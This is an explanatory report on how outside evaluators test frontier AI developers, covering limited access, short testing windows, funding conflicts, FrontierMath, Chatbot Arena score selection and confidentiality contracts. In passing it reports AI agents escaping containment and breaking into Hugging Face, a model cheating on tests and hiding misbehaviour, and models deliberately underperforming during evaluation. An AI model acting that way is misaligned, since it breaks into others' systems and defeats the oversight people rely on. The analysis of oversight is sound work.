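# Informal Pressure and Side Deals in the Independent Evaluation of AI Developers

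## Who evaluates AI developers, and what informal pressure means here

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models and decide when to release them. These developers test their own models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and for bad behaviour, such as deceiving a user. They also invite outside organisations, called evaluators, to do some of the testing or to check their written claims about safety. Customers, insurers and legislators have few other independent sources on what an unreleased model can do, because most of the relevant facts are confidential.

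The evaluator is in a weak position because the developer chooses whether to invite it, what to show it and often what it may publish. An evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to keep the developer content, and this can influence its report without a bribe, a threat or even a conversation. Much of the best evidence on whether this happens in practice comes from older professions with the same problem, such as tax inspection and financial auditing.

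The question became pressing in late 2026, after OpenAI's models escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place evaluators inside the company. By December, six companies had agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, but *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Developers were therefore choosing auditors and settling terms within weeks, in a very small field. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* reports that METR, one of the most prominent evaluators, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. Anthropic itself acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what an embedded evaluator should see or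 how it should report.

### Kinds of evaluator

Non-profits do much of the best-known work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies AI agents to learn whether developers are on course to lose control of them. These agents carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Donations pay for most of METR's work. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims or abilities from the people overseeing it. SecureBio measures what models can do in biology.

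Private firms are a more mixed group. The start-up Vals AI builds benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) that measure how well models do the work of particular industries. The consulting company Accenture agreed in September 2026 to place staff from its AI business, Faculty, inside Anthropic to test safeguards and assess whether models behave in line with human values.

Governments run evaluators too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, tests models before and after release. It examines whether models could help with chemical, biological or computer attacks, how they affect people's beliefs, how far they can act alone and how well their safeguards hold. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tests models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny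 of AI companies, reports that both institutes have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. A state body can bring national-security expertise that a charity lacks. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* warned that the science was too young for such tests to certify a model as safe.

### What evaluators examine, and what they need to see

Most evaluators test models by asking them sets of questions, giving them tasks such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer, having experts probe them freely, or comparing people who have the model's help with people who have only a search engine. Black-box access lets the evaluator only send requests and read the replies. White-box access lets the evaluator examine the model's internal workings, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Grey-box access lies between the two. Other details of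 access matter as much as these labels. A model that refuses dangerous requests may still have the dangerous ability, so testers need a version that doesn't refuse. Testers also learn more if they can read the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reported that access to this text helped assessors spot models that underperformed on purpose.

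An evaluator can also review a developer's own risk report, the document in which the developer argues that its models are safe enough. This work is mostly reading, and the weakness of any such review is that the developer supplies most of the facts. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic supplied an unredacted text. Reviewers sometimes disagree openly with the developer. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. Reviewers can also assess experiments that they could not run themselves. For gpt-oss, a model that OpenAI released for anyone to download, OpenAI asked assessors to criticise its methods because few outsiders had the equipment to repeat the work. OpenAI then published which recommendations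 it had adopted and why it had rejected the rest.

An audit is wider in scope, checking a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard using non-public information. Brundage and colleagues argue that it should cover the whole company. Otherwise, an evaluator could correctly report that a developer controls its flagship product well, but still mislead readers by missing a riskier model used inside the company. They propose grading audits by how much the auditor must take on trust, and give cost estimates that they call very uncertain.

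| Level | Length | Access | What can still escape the auditor | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, some internal documents | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Grey-box access, safety records, staff interviews | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision | Deception that defeats the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
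| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues expect an auditor to notice that a developer has shown it only flattering results from the second level up, but not below it. When they surveyed practice at the end of 2025, most evaluators had no more access than an ordinary user. METR had more in early 2026, when four developers let it examine their most capable internal models and told it how they used and monitored AI themselves. Its early work on GPT-4 and Claude was a set of informal pilots without the access that a proper evaluation needs, so in *Clarifying METR's auditing role* it asked people not to say that it had audited those models.

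### An engagement from invitation to publication

The developer chooses the evaluator, the model and the date, and invites the evaluator to test. The two sides first negotiate which risks the evaluator will test for and which it will leave out. They seldom have much time. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

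The developer and the evaluator then negotiate a contract that covers payment, confidentiality and the right to publish. They negotiate each contract separately and keep it confidential, so outsiders rarely learn the terms. OpenAI offers every assessor payment or free use of its models, though some decline, and states that no payment depends on the results. Brundage and colleagues think such a rule is necessary but not sufficient, because an evaluator may still suspect that future work or access depends on a favorable report.

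Once the developer grants access, the parties negotiate how many days the evaluator gets, which versions it can test, and whether safeguards are on. The evaluator may also get less than was agreed. SecureBio accepted five business days to examine OpenAI's Astra model, although AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, warns that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio cut back its plans to fit, but according to its disclosure, which NPR reported, it then got only four days.

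Bargaining can resume during testing if a surprising result means the evaluator needs more time. AISI described a tiered system that starts with quick automated tests lasting a few days. If these turn up something worrying, staff follow with one or two weeks of closer work and, in serious cases, several weeks of expert probing. An evaluator with four working days can run the quick tests and little else. To go further, it has to ask for more time just when its findings have started to look bad for the developer.

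The evaluator then writes a draft, and much of the bargaining at this stage is among its own staff, who must decide how firmly to word a conclusion and whether to include a finding based on only a handful of runs. The developer reads the draft, corrects mistakes, asks the evaluator to remove confidential details and sometimes disputes the conclusions. The evaluator decides which requests to resist, unless the contract gives the developer the final say, as it did when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

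The last round of bargaining is over when and how prominently to publish the findings. The evaluator may post a full report on its own website, or the developer may reduce the work to a few lines in its system card, the document that accompanies a new model. Some system cards do not name the evaluators. A few months later, the developer has another model to test and again decides which evaluators to invite.

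### Five things that are easily confused

An invented pair will help: Calder, a developer, and Harrow, the evaluator that tests its models.

A bribe is a benefit that one side gives in exchange for a particular finding, and both sides understand the exchange. It would be clearly wrong, for example, for a manager at Calder to pay Harrow's lead tester $50,000 to leave out a test in which the model explained how to culture a dangerous virus.

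An inducement is anything of value to the evaluator that may depend on what it finds. Calder gives Harrow free computing credits that cover half its research, and decides every January whether to renew them. The credits are an inducement even if Harrow discloses them in full and nobody at Calder ever mentions the report. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists others: regular contracts from a single company, shares in that company, and a later job there.

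Informal pressure is influence on findings that works through expected rewards or losses and is not mentioned in any contract. For example, a Harrow analyst has written that Calder's model "repeatedly" lied to its testers. She remembers that another evaluator has had no invitation since publishing a harsh report last year, so she changes the word to "occasionally". Calder has asked for nothing and may never know about the change. The inducement is the thing of value, in this case future invitations, and the pressure is the effect that the prospect of gaining or losing it has on what the analyst writes.

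A side deal is an understanding about terms or findings that the people relying on the evaluation do not know about. Harrow said in its report that it chose its own tests, but it had agreed by email to leave tests of computer attacks until the next model. The agreement involved no payment, and the reason for it may have been sensible, such as a shortage of staff. Harrow's fault was letting readers believe that it alone had decided what to test.

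Legitimate confidentiality and correction can look much like the other four from outside, since here too the developer asks for a change and the evaluator makes it. Calder points out that Harrow ran one test on an outdated version of the model. Harrow repeats the test, finds a lower failure rate, publishes the new figure and explains the change in an appendix. Calder also asks Harrow to delete a working method for breaking into a hospital's computers. Harrow deletes it and tells readers that it removed a technical detail that did not affect the conclusion. METR did something similar with the sabotage report, publishing reviews of an earlier and a later version and explaining how they differed. Evaluators can also impose secrecy themselves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of restriction, the strictest of which hides even from most colleagues which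 developer's unreleased model a team is testing. A good rule of thumb is whether the evaluator would make the same change if it were less flattering to the developer, and whether the evaluator could tell readers why.

### Changed, changeable, or only tempting

Accusations in this field often fail to distinguish between three claims of very different strength. The strongest is that someone changed a finding. To show this, an investigator needs an early draft to compare with the published text, a witness, or a back-check, in which a second inspector independently examines a sample of the same cases. A weaker claim is that someone could have changed a finding, which a contract can establish by itself if it lets the developer approve the text. The weakest is that someone had a motive to change a finding, which a list of fees, credits and job offers is enough to show. A motive may have no effect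 without power over the text, and many people with both behave well.

The GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation supports the middle claim. OpenAI had the power to withhold or alter what METR wrote, and METR's notice disclosing this contains no sign that OpenAI used it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which resulted from its work with the four developers, is a harder case. In it, METR wrote that its need for good working relationships had affected the design of the exercise and its willingness to contest companies' requests to remove passages. This is first-hand evidence that informal pressure changed a process, rather than only evidence of a motive. It does not establish that the pressure changed any conclusion, and METR stands by its conclusions.

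The three claims also differ in the evidence available for them. Contracts and payments can be traced through records, but there is no record when an analyst softens a sentence before anyone else sees it. So when drafts are confidential and nobody repeats the tests, a lack of proven distortion is weak evidence that there was none.

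## Money, access and undisclosed arrangements between developers and evaluators

Most of what the public knows about these arrangements comes from the parties themselves. Evaluators have described them in footnotes, on funding pages and, in the best-known case, in an apology.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI is a non-profit research group that tracks trends in AI and builds benchmarks. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours each. Epoch keeps nearly all of them private, because a model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics. Earlier models such as GPT-4 had solved less than 2% of the problems, according to Fortune (2025). On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored slightly above 25%.

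On the same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. The first four versions of Epoch's paper had not mentioned OpenAI. In *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, an Epoch contractor complained that many people who worked on the problems had not known about the connection either.

In January 2025 Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explained that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI could read the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a holdout set of 50 problems. Epoch was still finishing that set a month after OpenAI had announced o3's score. Epoch could test any developer's model on the problems and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else, so OpenAI could study problems that its competitors could not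 see.

A spoken promise barred OpenAI from training on the answers. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, called it a "verbal agreement" in his reply to the LessWrong post. OpenAI may well have honoured it, and one of its researchers said that the company had not used the problems to guide o3's development at all. But outsiders cannot check a spoken promise, and a ban on training leaves other uses open. For example, a developer that holds the answers can score several versions of a model and release the best one, or adjust the model's instructions until the score rises. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but The Decoder reported him as saying that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the holdout set.

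Epoch's explanations for its silence were not quite consistent. Besiroglu apologised and said the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing the funding earlier. In its later statement, Epoch confirmed that it had needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public. It had asked before the announcement in November and received permission only shortly before OpenAI presented o3. But the contract had never prevented Epoch from telling the mathematicians that an AI company was paying for their work. Epoch accepted that it should have told them more systematically. It also admitted that when it disclosed the funding in December, it had left out who owned the problems and who could see them.

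Until 20 December, this was fully a side deal. Readers of the paper relied on the benchmark without knowing that a company whose models it would rank had paid for it and held most of the answers. That company also decided when readers could find out.

Whether the deal affected o3's score is a separate question. Epoch's own tests gave different results from OpenAI's, but Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists ordinary reasons for a gap. OpenAI may have used better software around the model or let it compute for longer on each problem. The two organisations also used different selections of problems, one of 180 and the other of 290. In June 2026 Epoch AI released an update that addressed errors in 42% of the benchmark's problems, so the early scores were a rougher measure than people thought at the time.

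Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start, and to publish such agreements without waiting for a complaint. FrontierMath's page now states that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch has continued to work for OpenAI, which commissioned harder problems and, in 2026, an audit of the benchmark's data.

### Chatbot Arena and the best of many scores

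Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks AI models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two anonymous models and picks the better one. The operator, LMArena, turns millions of these votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from the results of head-to-head matches. If two models have scores *a* and *b*, the chance that a voter prefers the first is 1 / (1 + 10^((*b* − *a*)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of votes between the two.

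LMArena lets developers test unreleased models on the site under false names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined how developers used this, combining records of 2 million votes that covered 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. To find the hidden models, they also collected about 5,800 match-ups at random from the site in early 2025 and recorded how the anonymous models identified themselves. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the weeks before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. LMArena's rules permitted selective disclosure, since a developer could test many variants, release the one that scored best and leave the other scores unpublished.

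The study has a conflict of interest too, which its authors state openly. Many of them worked for Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard, and they began the work after noticing that the site was showing one of their models less often than its rivals.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer submits five identical copies of a model whose true score is 1200. Only a limited number of people vote on each copy, so the results vary by luck, and the copies score 1192, 1207, 1198, 1213 and 1190. The average is 1200, but the developer publishes 1213. A competitor enters a slightly better model once, gets its true score of 1205 and ranks lower.

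The size of the effect depends on how many copies the developer tests and how noisy each score is. If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected inflation is the typical error (one standard deviation) multiplied by 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty.

| Identical copies tested | Expected inflation if the typical error is 10 points | Expected inflation if the typical error is 5 points |
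|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Cohere's models had a margin of error of roughly 20 points either way, which corresponds to a typical error of 10 points. Four times as many votes would halve that margin.

Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site by entering two identical copies of a small Cohere model without telling LMArena that they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, both of which Cohere had considered good enough to release. Those scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

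Their simulated estimates are less reliable. A summary in the paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants, but the main text gives about 50 points from testing twenty, although more variants should produce a larger gain. Under the formula above, these gains would require the variants' scores to have spreads of about 65 and 27 points, respectively. Voting luck alone does not produce spreads that wide, so the simulated variants must also have differed in quality. Releasing the best of several models that differ in quality is ordinary product development, and the released model mostly deserves its score.

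LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, made much the same objection in its reply. It wrote that the spread in the simulation was arbitrary and that its own analysis gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Eleven points would raise a model's chance of winning a vote from 50% to slightly under 52%. LMArena also said that the scores of the two identical copies lay within each other's margins of error, so the difference was noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer that keeps the highest of many scores benefits from noise.

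The more important disagreement is about which votes count towards the published score. LMArena keeps collecting votes after a model's release, which gradually corrects a score that started too high by luck. The share of the inflation that remains is about equal to the share of votes that date from private testing. But LMArena used to announce a score once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the beginning of testing. A score announced on release day, when journalists and customers are most attentive, could therefore rest entirely on the votes that the developer had used to choose the model.

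LMArena partly conceded this. It promised to label such scores "provisional" until 2,000 new votes were in, but only where a developer had tested more than ten models at once, so the rule would not have covered Google's ten. LMArena's first public response had stressed that it published a score only for the model that a developer released. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed with that response because it did not address the central complaint, that developers could test dozens of models and quietly drop those that scored worse.

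The two sides also disagree about whether LMArena favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some developers knew they could enter many variants. LMArena replied that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use it if there was capacity, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself in 2025. But it also promised to make explicit in a future version of the policy that everyone may test several variants, which suggests that the existing version was not explicit about this. Private testing was common. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests, compared with about 400 public models.

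Besides a score, developers that take part can collect the requests that visitors type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI and Google had each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third. When they trained a model with a large share of Arena data, its win rate on a related benchmark, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 questions marked by an AI model, so the result may not hold for human voters. Singh and colleagues suspect that concessions to large developers gradually led to some of the site's problems. That would be a form of informal pressure, since a leaderboard without the leading models would attract few visitors, but they offer no direct evidence of it.

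### Who grants access, and for how long

Chatbot Arena can rank a model once it is on sale, whereas testing before release needs the developer's consent. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations up to September 2026, and METR worked with the developer on 12 of them. The other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. Developers that consent may also restrict access. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), most outside evaluations still gave the evaluator no access to the live systems that developers use internally.

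Time is the easiest part of access to measure. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected the testing periods that developers and evaluators had disclosed. An AI model did much of the research, which miclchen spot-checked. Many evaluations are missing because nobody published their length.

| Model | Released | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
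| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (OpenAI) | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
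| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most such evaluations. Only GPT-5 comes close to this. METR first received a version of it four weeks before release. Some earlier models had longer outside testing. Outside experts began probing GPT-4o, for example, about two and a half months before its release in May 2024, although individual testers may have had much less time.

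Short testing windows limit what an evaluator can find. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) explains that evaluators with three weeks or less can look for obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones or repeat a test that failed. They may therefore miss a dangerous ability that appears only with specially built tools. Even a developer with nothing to hide would prefer a short window, because longer testing takes up its staff and can delay a release while competitors go ahead.

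An evaluator can decline to draw a conclusion when it has done too little work to support one. Apollo Research received a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, twelve days before Anthropic released the model. Apollo judged that the necessary experiments would take significant time and declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic reported this in its system card, so readers at least knew the assessment was missing.

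The most direct description of pressure is in an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, where Brundage and colleagues write that evaluators "may face implicit pressure" to avoid findings or disclosures that would endanger their access to future models. They add that publishing safety incidents can bring hostile press coverage, which gives developers a reason to hide the incidents and evaluators a reason to soften their criticism. They think financial auditors and similar professions face the same temptation, but that compulsory audits, standard contracts and regulators partly protect them.

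This is expert testimony from authors who relied on their own experience where they found no published evidence. Several work for METR, Apollo Research and other evaluators. They have first-hand knowledge of the work, but they do not count softened reports or describe a particular one, and by writing "may" they leave open how often it happens. Some also work for organisations that would benefit if audits became common. Their more concrete complaints carry more weight. They report that developers have changed a model during an evaluation, set very low limits on how many requests an evaluator could send, and often declined to promise not to train on the evaluator's test questions.

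To preserve its relationships with the four developers in its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR let any of them withdraw before approving the use of their confidential information, and it would not have told readers that a company had dropped out. According to a footnote in the report, METR also left out some unflattering claims that it thought were neither fully defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. A careful author might drop weak claims anyway, but avoiding comparisons is harder to defend on grounds of accuracy, because a customer or regulator would often want to know which developer was doing worse.

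An evaluator that publicly reviews a developer's claims does not always lose its access. In May 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's argument about the risks from automated research (METR 2026). METR's *Updates* show that it later tested Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September and reviewed two sections of Anthropic's next risk report in the autumn. However, dropping METR soon after a public review might have embarrassed Anthropic, and a small, little-known evaluator does not have the same protection.

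### Fees, tokens, donors and shares

METR takes no payment for its evaluations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. It receives donations, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026, and has a small contract with the European Commission's AI Office. However, developers give it what METR calls "significant free tokens", the units of text by which they charge for using a model. METR uses these for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations. If a developer withdrew them, METR could probably buy tokens for publicly sold models, but it could not use donations to buy access to unreleased ones.

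Apollo Research takes almost the opposite view. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair pay and that developers should generally be charged the market price. The policy rejects fees that depend on the result, as well as separate grants or investments from companies that Apollo evaluates or expects to evaluate. One advantage of a fixed fee over free tokens is that once the contract is signed, the developer owes the money whatever the evaluator finds. But an organisation that pays its staff from fees depends on developers to offer further contracts, whereas METR could still pay salaries if it lost every developer's goodwill.

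Epoch AI gets most of its funding from donations and also sells its services. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, including an evaluation of a Google DeepMind mathematics system on FrontierMath in 2026. Epoch says that it looks for full editorial independence when choosing partners, and that it charges them at least as much as industry consultants would, to avoid subsidising them. It publishes the size of most large donations but not what each developer paid, so readers cannot judge whether Epoch could afford to lose a developer's business.

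Donors to evaluators can have a financial stake in AI developers. Epoch's supporters include Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, who gave it $600,000 in January 2025. That is small beside the $22.7 million that the foundation Coefficient Giving provided in October 2026 alone. METR does not accept donations made by employees of leading AI companies or at their direction, but such a rule does not cover former employees or outside investors, whose wealth may depend just as much on a developer's success.

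Some firms sell developers the material for training their models and then rank the results. In *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, Bansal and Maini (2024) used Scale AI as their main example. They argued that such a firm could favour its customers unintentionally, because the people who write its training examples may share the tastes of the people who judge its tests. To illustrate this, they used two AI models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in place of two data companies. They trained one copy of a third model on GPT-4o's answers and another on Claude's, then had both GPT-4o and Claude judge the two copies on 805 requests. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers 61% of the time, and GPT-4o preferred its own copy 51% of the time.

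The two judges clearly disagreed, but the experiment cannot show which of them was biased. Claude's copy may have been better, in which case GPT-4o was favouring its own. AI models are also an imperfect substitute for human experts. Still, the experiment shows how a business relationship could skew a ranking even when nobody is trying to please a customer.

Evaluators can have ties to developers through earlier jobs. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, both used to work at OpenAI. The field is so small that an evaluator would be hard to staff without former employees of developers, who also know where to look for problems. But they may still have friends at the company or own shares in it. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from the evaluation of that developer. This policy covers shares, but not a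 tester's hope of a future job with the developer.

An evaluator can also be an investor. Epoch AI holds AI and semiconductor shares as part of a diversified portfolio, and argues that any gains will give it more money when its work matters most. A single benchmark result will hardly affect the value of such a portfolio, so the shares create a weaker motive than a contract with one developer. But the motive is the same in every evaluation, because Epoch profits when investors are optimistic about AI.

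These policies work well for money, which an evaluator can refuse, disclose or replace. Access is harder to control, because an evaluator that refuses it cannot test unreleased models. METR promises to disclose in its reports any conflict it cannot remove, which may be all an evaluator can do alone about access.

### Where the record shows distortion

Chatbot Arena is the clearest case of a distorted result. LMArena's own calculation implies that private testing raised scores, at least for a while, although LMArena considers the effect small. Outsiders cannot work out how much any particular model gained because the scores of the dropped variants remain private. The distortion came from a rule that suited developers, and there is no evidence that any developer paid for it.

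METR's footnote shows that the process changed and some claims were left out, but not that any conclusion changed. In the FrontierMath case, the concealment is proven and OpenAI had the means to raise its score, but there is no evidence that it did. A published result for o3 on the holdout set, run with OpenAI's original settings, would be much better evidence than either side's assurances.

Short testing windows make evaluators more likely to miss something, whatever the developer's reasons for them. The fees, free tokens, donations and shares give evaluators a motive to be lenient, but so far nobody has linked any of them to a specific altered finding.

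## Confidentiality agreements and control over what evaluators publish

Confidentiality agreements usually prevent outsiders from comparing an evaluator's drafts with the text it publishes. They also determine, before testing starts, how much of a bad result can become public. Most of these contracts are secret, but OpenAI has published extracts from some of its own, and METR has described the terms of several of its engagements.

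### Four separate rights

A contract can give or withhold the right to say that an evaluation took place, to publish its conclusions, to publish the evidence for them, and to say that the developer removed something. Evaluators often have only some of these rights.

Suppose that Harrow, the invented evaluator, may not reveal that it tested Calder's model. If the tests go badly and Calder keeps quiet, readers cannot distinguish a model that failed from one that nobody tested. They should also trust the good reports less. Say that Calder hires ten evaluators, of whom seven are reassured and three alarmed, and only the seven publish. Readers who don't know about the other three will see a unanimous verdict and won't ask what happened to them. Economists have studied when people can infer bad news from silence, and people cannot do so if they don't know that there was anything to report. The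 developers in METR's *Frontier Risk Report* were protected from this inference because any of them could withdraw without an announcement. In its confidentiality rules, METR also warns staff against even confirming that they lack access to a model, because if they deny having access to one model, people can draw conclusions when they decline to answer about another.

If Harrow may announce the evaluation but needs Calder's approval to publish its conclusions, a long silence after the announcement could mean a dispute or just a slow legal department. When a report does appear, a critical conclusion is more believable than a favourable one, because Calder had a reason to block it.

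If Harrow publishes a conclusion without the evidence for it, readers have to trust Harrow's judgement as well as its honesty. Harrow might write that Calder's model "rarely" helps with computer attacks when the model helped in 12 of 400 attempts. A hospital could reasonably consider 3% too high, but it couldn't make that judgement without the figure.

If Calder removes something from Harrow's report and Harrow has no right to say so, the report will look complete when it isn't. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, accepted terms of this kind for a review of how OpenAI monitors its own AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators had no independent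 right to disclose the redactions. They told readers about this restriction and said they expected more openness in future, but readers still can't tell whether anything was removed from the summary.

### OpenAI's contracts and METR's notes on independence

In November 2025, OpenAI published extracts from its agreements with outside assessors. One extract allows an assessor to publish its research only if the research discloses no confidential information and OpenAI has approved the text in writing. Confidential information includes the outputs of any unreleased OpenAI model and anything the assessor creates or discovers by using it. Another extract makes the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an assessor that considers them unfair cannot quote them in protest.

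Some of this secrecy expires. A model counts as non-public only if OpenAI has not released it by the time the assessor wants to publish. But the definition applies to each version of a model separately. Assessors often learn the most from a version without safeguards, which OpenAI is unlikely ever to release, so the most informative results may stay confidential the longest. A third extract ends confidentiality after two years for most information, but not for trade secrets. OpenAI went from o1-preview to GPT-5.6 Sol in less than two years, so most findings would be about obsolete models by then. The same extract allows disclosures that a law or court requires. None of the extracts allows an assessor to warn a regulator on its own initiative, though the full contracts may.

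METR attached a "note on independence" to its reports on GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) and GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026). In the November note, METR said that it had worked under a standard NDA and that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. METR and OpenAI had an "informal understanding" that this team would check for confidential information and intellectual property, not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR said that it had not changed any conclusion, takeaway or tone because of the review. However, OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight or accountability" that the public could rely on. It repeated nearly all of this word for word in the June 2026 note.

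The understanding was narrower than OpenAI's description of its review. OpenAI says it checks publications for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality, and the published clause requires approval without limiting the grounds for refusing it. This matters because a dispute about accuracy can easily become a dispute about a conclusion. If METR writes that a model tried to deceive its testers, for example, OpenAI could call that a factual error. Protecting trade secrets also doesn't easily explain, on its own, why communications staff were involved, although they may only have been coordinating the announcement.

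METR told its readers about this, so it was not a side deal. But like OpenAI's spoken promise about the FrontierMath answers, it depended on goodwill. If OpenAI had broken it, METR could have refused to publish or declined the next invitation, but explaining the dispute in public might have breached the contract.

The redactions that METR has described in detail seem modest. In a LessWrong comment after the GPT-5 evaluation, METR's Lucas Sato wrote that METR had removed details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some background about an interim report it had sent to OpenAI. He said that none of this affected METR's conclusions or tone. The longer extracts might have helped other researchers judge the model's reasoning for themselves. His list shows that an evaluator can sometimes describe what it removed without revealing secrets.

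Information that an evaluator receives in confidence can matter more than the passages it deletes. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wanted to know how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. It measured capability by time horizon, which is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR extended the past trend, allowed for the possibility that OpenAI had been using a similar model internally for 60 days, and got a worst case of about 13 hours by April 2026. To be safe, it assumed a limit of 20 hours. METR chose the 60-day figure itself, but confidential information it later received from OpenAI made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. Readers can follow the calculation but cannot see that information. METR also relied on several other assurances from OpenAI, which it summarised in a table but had not verified.

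There is some evidence that OpenAI kept to the understanding. In June 2026 it approved a report in which METR wrote that GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same software. METR also described the model's attempts to conceal misbehaviour. OpenAI would probably not have approved these statements if it had been using its veto to protect its image.

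METR's assurance has limits, though. It covers changes that METR made because of the review, but not wording that METR chose earlier, knowing who would read the draft. OpenAI also approved the text that contained the assurance. If OpenAI had insisted on a softer conclusion, METR might have published nothing, or published the report without the assurance. METR's habit of repeating the assurance is therefore useful, since careful readers would notice if it disappeared.

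In August 2026, METR and Redwood Research reported on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. METR (2026) wrote that the investigators had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI. Such edits can make a report fairer, and both organisations stood by their findings, but outsiders cannot compare the drafts. OpenAI had also set the terms of the investigation and, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, limited it to the week of the attack, although the agents had been breaking into other systems for two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period in less depth, and Redwood Research noted that the investigators had not seen that report before publication.

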